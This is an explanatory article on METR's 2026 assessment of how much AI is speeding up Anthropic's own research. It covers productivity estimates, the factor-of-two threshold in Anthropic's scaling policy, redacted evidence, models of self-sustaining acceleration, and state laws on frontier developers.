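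Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. For example, a researcher might run ten cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ the amount of other work and $\beta$ the share of time that coding took before AI, then research output is

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}.$$

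If $\beta = 0.5$ and the amount of code grows eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$. Kwa found that this estimate changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

The estimate assumes that the new lines are worth as much as the old ones. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, a value near the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to around two. Some of the code may also be barely useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting this as four years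 saved would be misleading, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. The laboratory as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Kwa cites, suggests raising the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55. A researcher speed-up of 2.83 then gives

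$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

for research and development overall. The result is close to the 1.78 from Amdahl's law only by coincidence, since one calculation allows for the other half of an engineer's day and the other for a limited supply of computing power.

By the same formula, the staff's answer of four would mean an overall speed-up of about 2.1. Yet Anthropic stated in April that its overall speed-up from AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling. The company must have discounted the poll heavily or believed that labour matters less than Greenblatt's formula assumes.

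### METR's objections to the February risk report

Anthropic had already relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and found that it didn't support the conclusion.

The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one such mistake would shift the result by five percentage points. METR also objected more broadly that the report considered only the full automation of research. AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could automate all of it.

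METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so since its release. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had also given METR a non-public supplement with an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and evidence that would show a change earlier.

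### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version in force since July. Progress in capabilities must be, or look likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

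In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Saturated tests can't measure how much better the newest model is, because every new model scores near the maximum.

METR read a private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

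A company that estimates 1.97 can truthfully say that it hasn't reached two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which is right, since nobody can measure this quantity to within a few hundredths. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

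Part of the disagreement arises because the public statement compared Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares current progress with past progress. If AI made progress 1.6 times as fast and better training methods made it 1.25 times as fast, progress would be $1.6 \times 1.25 = 2$ times as fast as before, although AI alone wouldn't have doubled it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

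The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

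Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including scores for unreleased models. METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove non-public information from the published text. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to, Brinsa reports. It therefore depended on Anthropic's own scores for the models that mattered most, and an error in those scores would have carried over into its estimate.

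### Measuring the rate of progress

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. These scores allow an old model to be compared with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

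Indices of this kind usually give each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$. They then assume that the model's score on the benchmark is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $a$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. With $a = 1$, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one point higher and 95% when it is three points higher. A computer finds the values of $C$ and $D$ that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then plot each model's capability against its date and measure how steeply the line rises.

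METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. It compared the rise since October 2025 with the rise from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
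| Rates that wouldn't have surprised METR | around 1.3 or 3 |

A rate 1.9 times the earlier one means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range from 1.1 to 2.9 mostly reflects a weakness of the index, which is that nobody knows how far apart a hard benchmark and a very hard one should be on the scale. If a researcher assumes a wider gap, going from passing only the hard benchmark to passing both counts as more progress. METR found that most of these assumptions about the gap fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

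METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Understated earlier results would make the acceleration look larger than it was, and a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have the same effect.

The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. The newer internal models stayed on the steeper trend line and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

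The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the rise at the top end of Epoch's index. If so, Anthropic's index would be better at detecting progress that feeds back into AI research but worse at measuring progress in general.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks. Models could improve twice as fast on those tasks without getting better any faster at choosing research problems, so Salvaggio's doubt about training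 on answers that a computer can check applies here.

### Deciding what caused it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Compute had been growing, but steady growth would have raised the index at the same rate in both periods.

The other causes were harder to separate, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

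METR judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, not a measurement. It also implies a smaller effect than it may seem to. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the increase is 0.9, of which 80% is 0.72. Without AI, progress would have run at about 1.18 times the earlier rate, so AI made it

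$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even at METR's central estimates, therefore, AI hadn't doubled Anthropic's progress, although the policy's threshold may require only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration might come from a new training method rather than from coding agents. The method uses reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, its index of the best models began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started using this method. nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each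 company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents.

METR's judgement about late 2025 is compatible with this explanation. The dispute is about what has kept progress fast since then. A new training method could produce a steeper line that stays straight, whereas help from improving models should eventually bend the line upwards. One year of data on a handful of models can't distinguish the two. METR had other evidence for its 80% figure, but readers can't examine it.

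### The redactions

METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra says Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent acceleration, and Mowshowitz says it removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other researchers might have read it differently.

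According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

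That concern is reasonable, because an exact account of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But the evidence that best explains an acceleration will usually also be the most useful to a competitor, so the same argument will apply to every future assessment. METR did not endorse the argument, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

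Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing the details. It could let a second evaluator examine the same evidence independently. It could also publish a hash of the complete report now, so that anyone who saw the report later could confirm it had not changed.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Just before METR published, Anthropic had written in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

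Cotra then estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She says a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to two units per year and compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms must contribute 1.5 units, three times as much as before. On her assumptions, the factor is between two and three.

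Researchers need chips as well as time to improve algorithms. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed, close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

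Cotra's estimate is much higher than Kwa's 3.5, the researcher speed-up that would double overall research and development. This is mainly because she assumes better algorithms must make up for compute that isn't growing faster. She also attributes more of the doubling to AI than METR does in its central estimates. If AI made progress only 1.6 times as fast, algorithms would have to contribute 2.2 times as much in the equal case, and labour would have to rise about fivefold before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate's match with the Slack polls adds little support, because METR considered those answers very loose evidence.

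Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also expects full recursive self-improvement to be possible in less than a year on a naive extrapolation, but METR's result did not surprise him. It did surprise other forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because the analysis is redacted, outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it might have missed.

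### When acceleration would sustain itself

The rate of AI progress can double and then stay at the new level. For the extrapolations to hold, each improvement must lead to enough further improvement to keep the rate rising, even if the company gets no additional people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

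Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The amount by which it improves each year is $\dot{A}$, and the capability of the resulting AI is $C$. An elasticity, written $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$, is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

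The term $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. In most industries it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The product describes the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps find better algorithms. If the sum is exactly one, $\dot{A}$ grows in proportion to $A$, so progress continues at the same percentage rate. If it is below one, the rate falls unless the company adds people or chips.

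To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. The 6.5 comes from data on how capability rises with training compute, and means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so $r = 1$ and $e$ must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that $e$ has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

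At 9%, the product is about 0.59, so the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself. But the result depends heavily on $r$. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, $r$ would be $\ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and the required increase would fall to 7.3%, which is below the estimated 9%. If efficiency rose threefold but research effort grew 4.5-fold a year, the required increase would be 21%. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than it used to.

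The paper's two METR co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The data also show that $e$ has been rising. METR's assessment came out after the paper. If a moderate rise in the index produced a large gain in researchers' productivity, that would suggest a value higher than 9%.

Fast progress is not enough to show that the condition holds. Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Progress can be rapid without reinforcing itself, and it can start to reinforce itself before anyone sees it speed up. METR's estimate of 1.9 is therefore compatible with either case.

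In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, writes that the assessment made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating (Davidson, 2026). Research has sped up without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against the view that such a shortage would stop any acceleration immediately. But a shortage could still appear later, and some better algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs.

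The loop could also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. AI can make it at most twice as fast, and further progress then depends on parts of the process that AI may be worse at improving. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. An index full of coding tasks would show this as rapid progress.

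Better data could narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. No public data exist on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. The easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could do all of this without revealing their training methods.

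### Who can demand the evidence

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory has to give such access in the future. METR's *Notes* include a guide for laboratory staff to the state laws that now cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers. Faster research isn't an incident, so these duties alone wouldn't have produced METR's data.

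Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, Anthropic's auditors would have to examine whether the company had crossed the factor-of-two threshold. But on Cotra's extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive before the first audit.

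Congress could act sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full report, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. Investors also have some power now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, because a company can be liable for misleading statements in its filings. That gives the warning about the threshold more legal weight than a similar sentence in a voluntary risk report.

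Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's assessment took 77 days, so evaluators already working inside the company could just about complete a similar one during the wait. They would still need a legal right to show a regulator the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.
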